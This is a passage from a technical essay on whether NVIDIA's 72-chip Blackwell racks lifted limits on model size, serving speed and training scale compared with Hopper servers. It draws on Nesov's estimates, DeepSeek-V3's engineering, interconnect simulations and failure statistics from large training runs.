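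The increase is more than tenfold only when compared with Hopper servers. A GB200 rack has 21 times the memory of an H100 server and 12 times that of an H200 server, but about nine times that of a server with eight B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Most of the increase comes from connecting nine times as many chips, so a developer who bought Blackwell in eight-chip servers got little of it.

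Google has connected blocks of 64 TPUs with copper cables since 2018, as Patel and Nishball (2024) point out in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. The TPU v5p, released at the end of 2023, has 95 GB of memory, so a 64-chip block holds 6 TB. If memory per domain was what limited models, Google had a way around the problem more than a year before NVL72 racks shipped in volume. This comparison makes the TPUs look somewhat better than they are, because they pass data from neighbour to neighbour, while switches in an NVL72 rack connect every chip to every other. Mixture-of-experts models send data between many pairs of chips at once, so the switched design suits them better.

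### A model with 3 trillion parameters

Nesov estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has about 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic has not disclosed the number, and Elon Musk has put Opus models at about 5 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 trillion parameters would need 3 TB for its weights in FP8, which uses one byte per parameter. If its users' conversations averaged 50,000 tokens and its cache were like Qwen's, each conversation would take up another 16.4 GB on average.

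The model needs at least five H100 servers to hold its weights, and five leave only 0.2 TB free, enough for 12 conversations. A developer who follows the half-and-half rule needs ten servers, or 80 chips. One GB200 rack holds the whole model with more than 10 TB left over.

The simplest way to spread a model over several servers is a pipeline. Each server holds some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and every token passes through the servers in turn. A pipeline adds memory but no speed for the individual user, since only one server at a time works on a given token. In a 72-chip rack, by contrast, all the chips can read their shares of the same layer at once.

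| | Ten H100 servers in a pipeline | One GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches | 3.4 TB | 10.4 TB |
| Conversations held | 207 | 634 |
| Conversations sharing each reading of the weights | about 21 | 634 |
| Time per token | 125 ms | 23 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 8 | 43 |
| Tokens per second for each chip | 21 | 379 |

These times include only memory reads. Arithmetic would add little time on the rack. If the model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, the calculation takes about 1.3 milliseconds at peak FP8 speed. Each user gets tokens five times as fast, and each chip produces 18 times as many.

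Only part of that 18-fold gain comes from keeping the model inside one domain. If the network between the H100 servers were infinitely fast, all 80 chips could read memory in parallel and each would produce about 108 tokens per second. The rack would still have a 3.5-fold advantage because Blackwell's memory is faster and larger. Real software performs between the pipeline and the perfect network, so the size of Nesov's effect depends on how well engineers can keep the slow links from delaying the chips.

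### Simulated and measured gains

The links inside an NVL72 rack carry 900 GB/s in each direction for each chip, while the usual network between servers carries 50 GB/s. Patel and Nishball simulated GPT-4 on H200 servers, using an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters. They split each layer among more chips to speed up the answers. When the split went beyond the eight chips joined by fast links in one server, throughput per chip fell by about 23 per cent, while each user's speed rose only from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second.

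When NVIDIA introduced the GB200 rack, it claimed 30 times the serving performance of the H200. The comparison used the FP4 number format for the GB200 but the slower FP8 format for the H200. Patel and Nishball estimated that the gain would be about 18 times if both used the same format, and less than eight times with short prompts and longer answers.

The cleanest measurement compares two Blackwell systems that have nearly the same chips and differ mainly in domain size. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* found that at 125 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as eight-chip B200 servers. The rack gained by spreading the model's experts over 16 or 32 chips without using the slow network. DeepSeek R1's weights also fit on one B200 server, so the gain did not come from making room for a model that had been too large.

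Extra memory can also matter when the domain stays the same. GB300 racks improve on GB200 racks mainly by having 1.5 times the memory and FP4 speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that they produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip on the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and attributes the gain beyond 1.5 times to the extra memory.

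Large savings in serving costs are weaker evidence for Nesov's argument than they may seem. NVIDIA advertises a 35-fold lower cost per token on GB300 than on Hopper for GPT-OSS-120B. But at four bits per parameter, that model's weights take up about 60 GB and fit on a single H100, so Hopper's small domain can't have prevented anyone from building it.

### The largest model worth serving

A developer can join a few domains in a pipeline before the answers become too slow. In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), this gives a ceiling on model size for each kind of hardware. Let R be the time a chip needs to read all of its HBM once, and suppose weights fill half of it. In a pipeline of N domains, a token waits R/2 in each for the weights, or NR/2 altogether. The caches add only R/2 in total, because each domain reads just the caches of the conversations passing through it at that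 moment. One pass through the model therefore takes

(N + 1) × R/2

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. He also assumes that speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the full model checks them together, triples the speed. Each pass can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds. For a GB200, R is about 23 milliseconds, so N can be at most 2. If the weights are in FP4, which packs two parameters into each byte, two racks can serve a model with about 27 trillion parameters. Two H100 servers can serve one with 1.3 trillion.

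Nesov puts R at 20 milliseconds for the H100, and NVIDIA's bandwidth figure gives 24, but both values lead to a pipeline of two servers. The speed target matters more, because a developer that accepts slower answers could use a longer pipeline and a larger model.

Nesov then compares each ceiling with the model size that would make the best use of that year's training compute. This requires assuming how much compute developers had. It also assumes that the best models use an eighth of their parameters for each token, and that developers should train them on 120 tokens per active parameter. Every figure in the table is Nesov's estimate.

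| Models of | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Best total size | Ceiling from the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion (H100) |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion (H200, H100) |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion (GB200) |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion (GB300, GB200) |

By this estimate, the hardware seriously constrained only the models of 2024, which should have been more than three times as large as the ceiling allowed. The 2025 row assumes that developers had enough GB200 racks within a year of the racks' release. If they had to wait longer, the constraint lasted into 2025.

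The table does not show how much capability developers lost because of the memory limit. A developer who cannot use a larger model can still spend the same compute on training a smaller one with more text. The corrected Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. Making a model 3.2 times smaller than the best size, and training it on 3.2 times as much text, raises its reducible loss by about 9 per cent. That is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.6, or losing around two months of progress at the frontier's overall rate. The formula describes models that use all their parameters for every token, so it may be inaccurate for a mixture of experts. Still, it suggests that removing the memory limit would not produce much of a jump through better pretraining alone.

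### From serving cost to capability

Reinforcement learning strengthens the argument, because how fast a model writes its attempts affects how much it can learn. At the speeds in the worked example, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes 1.7 hours on the H100 pipeline and 19 minutes on the GB200 rack. If each round of learning had to wait for its attempts to finish, three months would allow about 1,200 rounds on the pipeline and 6,700 on the rack. Adding more H100 servers would produce more attempts per round but would not shorten each round.

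Developers can reduce this limit's effect by training the model on attempts from a slightly older version of it, so that training does not stop while the slowest attempts finish. They can also run smaller batches, which give faster answers at a higher cost per token. Nobody outside the companies knows how much these methods help for a model with trillions of parameters. An effect through reinforcement learning is therefore plausible, but its size is harder to estimate than that of the pretraining penalty.

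The other connection is commercial. A developer has little reason to make a flagship model that it cannot offer to most of its customers. Nesov reasons that doubling a model's size makes it only somewhat better, but might triple the cost of serving it if the larger version no longer fits the hardware efficiently. If so, developers would keep their models just under the largest size the hardware can serve efficiently, and build larger ones when new hardware raises that limit.

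Models stopped growing for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* traces this to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when serving became a large part of developers' spending on a model, which made smaller models more attractive. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used far more training compute than Llama 2 70B but was no larger. This explanation doesn't depend on a memory limit, because smaller models are cheaper to run on any hardware. A developer short of chips would have preferred them even if every Hopper domain had contained 72 GPUs.

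Nesov also notes that most of the tokens a commercial model processes are input, such as documents and earlier messages. The share was about 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the marketplace OpenRouter. A chip can process many input tokens at once, so their cost depends on arithmetic and the number of active parameters, and hardly at all on the model's total size. A larger domain therefore does little to reduce the cost of input tokens, but it lets a developer add more experts without raising that cost much.

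### DeepSeek-V3 across 40 servers

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model can run across many domains. In FP8, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in an eight-chip server. The company served the model on H800s, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. Its smallest unit for generating tokens had 320 chips in 40 servers, with a total of 25.6 TB of HBM, almost twice as much as a GB200 rack.

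DeepSeek placed one expert from each layer on each chip in these servers, rather than arranging the servers in a pipeline. Of the 320 chips, 256 held the model's ordinary experts, and the other 64 held extra copies of the busiest ones and of a shared expert that every token uses. At each layer, the system sends a token's intermediate results to nine experts, on whichever chips hold them, and collects their outputs. Each chip reads only a small part of the weights, so it reads them quickly, but the network has to carry the traffic between chips.

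Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated the limit this sets. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that the intermediate results for one token contain about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back, so with nine experts per token a chip must move about 6 megabytes per layer. At 50 GB/s, this takes 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches so that one can calculate while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. The model has 61 layers, so each token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second.

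With the 900 GB/s links of an NVL72 rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that this is purely theoretical, since it leaves out delays and assumes that computation takes no longer than communication. The lower theoretical limit, 67 tokens per second, matters more for the objection. It still leaves room for a usable service and is eight times the speed of the H100 pipeline in the worked example, so good software can recover much of the speed lost to the small domain.

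Nesov accepts that the ceiling is soft, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* argues that DeepSeek's design probably cannot be sustained for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 has only 37 billion active parameters, which keeps its intermediate results small. It also had to limit network traffic during training by sending each token to experts on at most four servers. Larger models have to send more data for every token at every layer.

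Under Nesov's own scaling rule, the length of the intermediate results grows at most with the square root of the number of active parameters. If the example's 3-trillion-parameter model uses an eighth of its parameters, it has 375 billion active ones, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Its intermediate results would be up to 3.2 times as long, so the network limit could fall from 67 to roughly 21 tokens per second. More layers would lower the limit further, and speculative decoding would raise it. A developer could therefore serve such a model on Hopper, but slowly. Nesov's argument still holds as a claim about cost and speed, but it gives weaker support for a sudden jump, because developers could accept higher costs and slower output to run a larger model before the new racks arrived.

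### Blackwell as a one-time repair

In 2025 Nesov called Blackwell "a one-time thing" that "essentially fixes a bug" in the Ampere and Hopper designs. The bug, in Nesov's view, was the eight-chip domain. NVIDIA designed Hopper before ChatGPT made large language models the chip's most important use. The company planned a 256-chip Hopper domain, but customers bought eight-chip servers almost exclusively. Nesov suggests that few of them needed a larger domain until reasoning models began to produce very long answers.

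The argument supports a jump from Blackwell, whose effects Nesov expected to become visible from late 2025, but it also gives reason to doubt that every hardware generation brings one. An eight-chip server of 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of HBM, the same as an eight-chip H100 server, so Hopper did not relax this limit. Rubin's NVL72 rack has the same capacity as the GB300 rack before it. Rubin's faster memory allows a longer pipeline, which raises Nesov's ceiling to 83 trillion parameters, but the estimated best size for a 2027 model is only 30 trillion. When no model has reached the ceiling, hardware that raises it makes answers faster or cheaper but does not change what developers can build.

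The increase was also less sudden for the industry as a whole than for NVIDIA's customers, because Amazon's and Google's systems offered 6 to 8 TB before NVL72 racks became common. Meanwhile, developers were finding ways to fit more into existing memory. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the space that weights need, and using 4 bits halves it again. Older chips can benefit too, since an H100 can store weights in FP4 and convert them to FP8 for the arithmetic. DeepSeek's compressed cache takes about a seventh as much space per token as Llama's. With four-bit weights and a compressed cache, the ten H100 servers in the example could hold about 1,400 conversations instead of 207.

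Nesov's later estimates include another, smaller step. Models that use only a thirtieth of their parameters for each token could perform as if they had about twice the training compute of those that use an eighth, provided there is enough data. They also need far more memory for the same number of active parameters, and Nesov expects NVIDIA's customers to have enough only with the 144-chip Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that a hard-to-make circuit board has delayed the rack by a year. NVIDIA replied only that its "roadmap is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (2026). Google's customers do not have to wait for Kyber, because a small Ironwood pod already has more than twice the memory of a GB300 rack.

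## Links between chips: how large a single training run can be

A few domains are enough to serve a model, but a frontier training run uses thousands, so much of the traffic between chips crosses the slow scale-out network. The investor Gavin Baker has argued that this network limited Hopper training runs to about 200,000 chips, so pretraining could not advance until Blackwell arrived. Whether he is right depends on what the chips send each other and how much of that traffic makes them wait.

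### Four ways to divide the work

Each training step runs forward through the model's layers to make predictions, then backward to calculate the gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. Developers divide this work in four main ways.

Data parallelism divides the batch among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its share of the text. The groups then add their gradients together, so every copy changes in the same way.

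Tensor parallelism divides the weight tables within a layer among chips. Each chip computes only part of the result of a multiplication, so the chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue. Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers, called pipeline stages, to different chips. Expert parallelism spreads each layer's experts over many chips. Both work much as they do in serving.

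| Method | What the chips send | How often | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step | Scale-out network |
| Tensor | Partial results for every token | After most multiplications | Scale-up domain |
| Pipeline | Intermediate results for every token | At each boundary between stages, forward and backward | Scale-out network |
| Expert | Intermediate results for every token, to each chosen expert | Out and back at each layer, forward and backward | Scale-up domain, if it is large enough |

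Large runs combine these methods. In a 2025 benchmark run on 2,496 Blackwell chips, NVIDIA placed one copy of Llama 3.1 405B on 64 chips in each of 39 racks. Each copy was split into eight pipeline stages of eight chips, and only the gradients left the rack. With eight-chip servers, each copy would have filled eight of them, and its pipeline would have crossed the scale-out network seven times.

Pipelines also leave chips idle, because later stages must wait for the first results. Developers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into pieces that follow one another through the stages. With P stages and m pieces, a simple pipeline is idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. A 16-stage pipeline is idle 48 per cent of the time with 16 pieces, but only 19 per cent with 64. Newer schedules can remove almost all of the idle time, though they still need about twice as many pieces as stages.

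### When communication costs no time

A chip can receive data while it calculates. Communication causes no delay as long as the chip has enough arithmetic to do in the meantime, which requires

operations per byte received ≥ F / W

Here F is the chip's speed in operations per second, and W is the number of bytes it can receive per second.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated this balance for tensor parallelism in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. Suppose each chip holds a square slice of the weight tables, d numbers wide, and processes b tokens. For two successive tables, it performs 12d²b operations and receives 8db numbers, or 16db bytes in BF16. That is 0.75d operations per byte, so the slice must be at least 4F/(3W) wide. The table uses peak BF16 speeds for F and assumes that W is 50 GB/s per chip on the scale-out network.

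| Chip and route | Operations needed per byte | Narrowest slice |
|---|---|---|
| H100, within a server | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| H100, between servers | 19,800 | 26,400 |
| GB200, within an NVL72 rack | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| GB200, between racks | 50,000 | 66,700 |

Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, has weight tables of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers. On H100s, the fast links would allow about 70 slices per table, but only the eight chips in a server share those links. Slices spread across servers would have to be more than twice as wide as the table's shorter side. On an NVL72 rack, the formula allows about 44 slices, and the rack has enough chips for all of them. The rack therefore lets five times as many chips share a layer without delay as the H100 server does. In practice the limit is less strict, because a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed needs slices only 40 per cent as wide.

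Data parallelism needs much less bandwidth. Each copy of the model receives about 4 bytes per parameter per step and performs six operations per parameter for every token, or 1.5 operations per byte for each token in its share of the batch. To avoid waiting on the network, H100s connected at 50 GB/s therefore need at least 13,200 tokens per copy, so a batch of 4 million tokens can keep about 300 copies busy. GB200s on the same network would need 33,300 because they finish the arithmetic sooner.

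### Baker's limit of 200,000 Hoppers

Baker made the argument in late 2025 on Patrick O'Shaughnessy's podcast (transcript at Versolexis). In Baker's account, chips must be "coherent" during pretraining, meaning that each has access to what all the others are doing, almost as if they shared a memory. xAI managed this with 200,000 Hoppers, but "you really can't get more than 200,000 Hoppers coherent". Developers then had to wait for the next generation, Blackwell, which was late. Baker concludes that reasoning models "kind of saved AI" by supplying about 18 months of progress that pretraining could not. Google avoided the delay because it had newer TPUs for Gemini 3.

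This is a clear version of the Blackwell claim, but Baker gives no reason why the limit should be 200,000 chips, which is the size of the cluster xAI built. Chips in different servers also do not share memory during training. In a data-parallel run, copies of the model work separately for most of each step and then combine their gradients, so adding copies makes this exchange only gradually harder.

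Network equipment does not impose the limit. Zhao and colleagues calculate that two layers of 64-port switches, of the type DeepSeek used with its Hopper chips, can connect 2,048 chips, and that three layers can connect 65,536. DeepSeek built eight two-layer networks side by side, one for each chip position in a server, which raised the capacity to 16,384 chips. By the same arithmetic, eight three-layer networks could connect 524,288. Zhao and colleagues estimate that adding the third layer raises the price of the network from about $4,400 per chip to $7,500.

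A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Suppose two data centres with 100,000 H100s each train a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, on batches of 4 million tokens. At 40 per cent utilisation, a step takes about 0.3 seconds. Each site has to send 2 terabytes to the other in every step, or 6.7 TB/s. That is very fast, but only about a tenth of one per cent of the combined bandwidth of the chips at one site. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre, which is short compared with the step. A mixture of experts would need a faster connection, because it has more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in this way, using data parallelism between groups of TPUs and model parallelism within them.

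Even if the limit were real, most developers had not reached it in 2024. At 40 per cent utilisation, 200,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOPs in three months. Nesov estimates that the models of 2024 used about 2 × 10^26 FLOPs of pretraining compute, which 65,000 H100s could supply in the same time. On those figures, developers were limited by the number of chips they had rather than by the links between them.

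### Bandwidth, batch size and delay

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wanted to find how large a training run could become before data movement slowed it down. They simulated three-month runs and searched for the best way to divide each one among chips. The table gives the training compute at which utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. Dense models use all their parameters for every token.

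| Hardware | Dense models (FLOPs) | Mixtures of experts (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100s, with fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

The limit for H100 servers was about a hundred times larger than any training run up to 2024. It is still 15 times larger than Nesov's estimate for 2026 models. Finishing a dense run of 2 × 10^28 FLOPs in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s running at full speed.

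That number applies to an enormous model, and a smaller one has less work to divide among chips. A fairer test of Baker's figure is the run that 200,000 H100s could complete in three months at full speed, about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs. For a dense model suited to that run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a limit of about 700,000 chips. They expect such estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred, so the theory does not rule out a limit near 200,000.

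Training runs are unlikely to stop growing suddenly once bandwidth becomes the constraint. Utilisation is expected to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the cluster would still increase total training speed by 1.6 to 1.7 times. The developer would get less for its money, but it could train a larger model without waiting for new hardware.

Batch size has a stronger influence on the limit than any specification of the chip. A larger batch supplies work for more copies of the model and more pieces for each pipeline. However, its purpose is to give a less noisy estimate of the gradient, and beyond a certain point extra text adds little. One standard approximation gives the improvement from a step as

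ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + n/b)

where b is the batch size, n measures the noise in the gradient, and ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. When b equals n, a step achieves half of the maximum. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation brings only a third more progress per step.

Nobody knows exactly how fast the useful batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. When they substituted a faster rule from an earlier DeepSeek study, the limit for H100s rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOPs. This was a larger effect than that of any hardware change they simulated.

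Delays put a hard limit on the size of a training run, though it is far above today's runs. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, and each training step for the previous step. On an A100, even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and the network adds a similar delay. A 100-layer model of the kind used in one estimate needs 400 such operations in sequence, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds on any number of chips. By that estimate, runs of more than about 10^31 FLOPs are impossible in three months, and better links could raise the limit by at most a factor of a hundred.

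### What a 72-chip domain adds to training

Mixtures of experts should benefit most from a larger domain, because they send a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 ordinary experts per layer. If they are spread over 64 chips, they take up eight Hopper servers but fit in one NVL72 rack. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) says that when experts span several eight-chip servers, their traffic can take up 30 to 50 per cent of the time for each training step. Removing that delay entirely would make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

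The measured gains are smaller, because software already hides much of the traffic on Hopper. The same report gives these speeds, in teraFLOP/s per chip:

| Model and format | H100 | GB200 | Gain | Gain in peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 368 | 1,048 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, BF16 | 320 | 750 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

On DeepSeek-V3, the GB200 gained about 14 per cent more than expected from its faster arithmetic alone. On Qwen3-235B, a smaller mixture of experts, it gained slightly less than expected. The DeepSeek-V3 test may have favoured the GB200 because it compared 256 GB200s with 1,024 H100s, while the Qwen3 test used 256 of each. Neither result suggests that Hopper's small domain was a severe obstacle to training models of this size.

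Large runs still depend on the scale-out network. In the MLPerf Training round of June 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave trained the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on up to 8,192 GB300s, which would fill more than 100 racks. CoreWeave used scheduling software to keep each group of experts within one rack where possible.

| GB300 chips | Minutes to target | Speed relative to 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 1 |
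| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.8 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.7 |

These results show diminishing returns, although CoreWeave advertises them as scaling "without seeing diminishing returns". The first doubling of the number of chips made training 1.8 times as fast, and the second only 1.5 times. Four times as many chips gave 2.7 times the speed, an efficiency of 69 per cent. The network may not explain all of the loss, because a larger cluster usually needs a larger batch, and the model may then have to be trained on more text to reach the same quality. A two-minute benchmark also has far less work to divide among its chips than a real training run.

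Even on these racks, software had to overlap the experts' traffic with arithmetic to avoid delays. NVIDIA reports that its programmers did this for almost all of the traffic during the main part of each step. When many chips send tokens to a popular expert at once, the traffic arrives in bursts that can overload some connections while others are free. The Ethernet network in the 8,192-chip run handled these bursts by spreading individual packets over all available paths and slowing the senders before queues overflowed.

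### DeepSeek-V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s, a version of NVIDIA's Hopper chip with slower links than the standard version. To comply with American export rules, NVIDIA had reduced the link speed within a server from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. DeepSeek's network had room for eight times as many chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that regulatory constraints kept the cluster small.

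The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layout with 16 pipeline stages and each layer's experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the reduced links made it inefficient. Data travelling to and from the experts still had to cross the slow network, and without further measures the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

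Engineers removed most of this delay in two ways. They designed a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one piece of the batch with the backward pass of another. The chip calculates for one piece while the other waits for data, as in DeepSeek's serving system. They also reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending chip transmits the token once to each server, where faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. Without the limit, a token's eight ordinary experts could be in eight different servers, and in that case the limit at least halves the traffic.

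These methods had drawbacks. Managing the communication occupied 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip, about 15 per cent. The four-server limit restricted which experts a token could use, so the hardware influenced the model's design. DualPipe also kept two copies of the parameters in memory, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work avoided the second copy. DeepSeek's engineers had to write much of the communication software themselves, some of it in low-level instructions for the chip.

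The restricted links did not make DeepSeek's chips slower than ordinary Hoppers. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. In NVIDIA's tests with Megatron Core, H100s with unrestricted links processed 1,412 tokens per second when training the same model. DeepSeek did have an advantage, because it had tailored its software to one model and one cluster, which NVIDIA's general-purpose library cannot do to the same extent.

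DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence about the largest runs, because its pretraining used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about a sixtieth of Nesov's estimate for frontier models in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* argues that the overlap will keep working for larger models as long as the ratio of arithmetic to communication stays the same. That may hold for the experts' traffic, but a cluster a hundred times larger would also need bigger batches or more ways to divide the model.

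### A wall or a cost

Comparing newer systems with DeepSeek's H800s gives a rough measure of how much better links help. In NVIDIA's tests of early 2026, GB200s processed 4,020 tokens per second when training DeepSeek-V3, 2.6 times as many as DeepSeek's H800s. Faster FP8 arithmetic alone would account for a gain of 2.5 times, which leaves almost none of the gain to attribute to the larger domain. By June 2026, GB300s with newer software had reached 6,338 tokens per second, 4.1 times DeepSeek's rate. Faster arithmetic leaves a factor of about 1.6 unexplained, and the larger domain can account for only part of that, since the GB300 also has more memory and power, and its software had 18 more months of development.

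If the links did account for the whole factor of 1.6, the gain would be equivalent to using 1.6 times the training compute. On the earlier estimate that a 2.5-fold increase in compute is worth three to four months of progress, this would add about two months. That is useful, but too small to support Baker's claim that pretraining had to stop and wait.

For training runs of the size developers have attempted so far, the evidence therefore suggests that interconnect adds overhead that a new generation can reduce, though not every generation does. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, the limit was lower for H100s than for A100s because arithmetic speed had increased more than network speed. Blackwell increased arithmetic speed by another factor of 2.5, and would have made the imbalance worse if NVIDIA had kept the eight-chip domain. The NVL72 rack helps keep the faster chips supplied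 with data. It also spares developers much of the specialised engineering that DeepSeek needed, and gives them more freedom in designing a mixture of experts.

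## Faults and unstable training on new hardware

The comparisons so far have been between working clusters. A training run that lasts months on thousands of chips also loses time to breakdowns, and a new hardware generation can increase or reduce those losses.

People use the term "training stability" when discussing three different problems. A chip, cable or switch can fail and stop the run. A chip can also return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. And training can go wrong on healthy hardware, when rounding errors or unsuitable settings make the loss jump (a loss spike) or keep rising (divergence).

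### The arithmetic of interruptions

In ordinary training all the chips must finish a step before the next one can begin, so one failed chip stops them all. To limit the damage, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else they need to resume. Let M be the mean time between failures, T the time between checkpoints, w the time it takes to save one, and u the time it takes to restart. A formula in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, then gives

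goodput ≈ (1 − (u + T/2)/M) / (1 + w/T)

Each failure costs the restart time plus, on average, half an interval of work done since the last checkpoint. Saving adds w to every interval. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while rare ones waste work at each failure. The total loss is smallest when the two costs, w/T and T/(2M), are equal, so the best interval is

T = √(2wM)

Young published this rule in 1974, and engineers still use it, as *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes. For the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, it led to a checkpoint interval of 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). That interval would be best if, for example, saving a checkpoint took two minutes and a failure occurred every 9.6 hours.

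*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually complete record of training interruptions. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, an average of once every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops, faulty high-bandwidth memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta still kept effective training time above 90 per cent, and the run needed major intervention by staff only three times.

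The formula can reproduce that result with plausible values. If saving took 30 seconds and restarting took five minutes, the best interval between saves would be about 14 minutes and goodput would be 90 per cent. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, the best interval would shrink to five and a half minutes, and goodput would fall to about 68 per cent. The formula is only approximate at losses this large, but it shows why reliability matters more as clusters grow.

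### Runs on 100,000 chips

Network link failures alone could cause that many stops. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each chip's link to the network lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first link failure in under half an hour.

Meta's own experience at this scale was worse. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, which left only 44 per cent of the time for training. Reconnecting the communication software during a restart took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000.

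Meta's engineers dealt with the problem in software by dividing the cluster into data-parallel copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs, and letting the healthy copies continue while a damaged one recovered. The recovering copy fetches the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all the copies match again. This cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80 per cent. Tests on 256 GPUs suggested that the missing contributions do not noticeably harm the final model, though Salpekar and colleagues had to extrapolate from these tests to the full cluster.

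The change made the same chips 1.8 times as productive. That equals a little over two months of progress, using the earlier conversion from compute.

### Failure rates in newer runs

The table compares published runs of very different sizes by counting stops per 1,000 chips per day.

| Run | Chips | Stops per 1,000 chips per day | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 0.47 | over 90% |
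| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 0.29 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting all chips together | about 100,000 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Pretraining on B200s | 504 | 0.61 | – |
| Reflection's Beam | 6,144 | 0.83 | 77% |

The figure for the B200s comes from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 55 days on 63 eight-chip servers. It includes only 17 faults, all of which the chips reported through error codes. Links between GPUs caused five of them, more than any other component. The sample is too small to show that Blackwell chips fail more often than Hoppers.

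Failure rates differ enough between clusters to hide a moderate effect of the chip. The two research clusters in *Revisiting Reliability* had 0.81 and 0.29 failures per 1,000 chips per day, almost the full range in the table. The rate on the less reliable cluster also varied sevenfold over the year, as engineers fixed problems and new ones appeared.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a pretraining run that took 21.9 days and restarted 103 times. Reflection relaunched the run for its final fifth with better fault detection, alert settings and checkpoint timing, and goodput rose from 73 to 92 per cent. That made the cluster about 1.26 times as productive, the equivalent of roughly one month of progress.

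Goodput understates the loss because a restarted run is slow at first. At Reflection, the median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step and another 50 minutes to return to 95 per cent of normal speed.

### The first year of the GB200 rack

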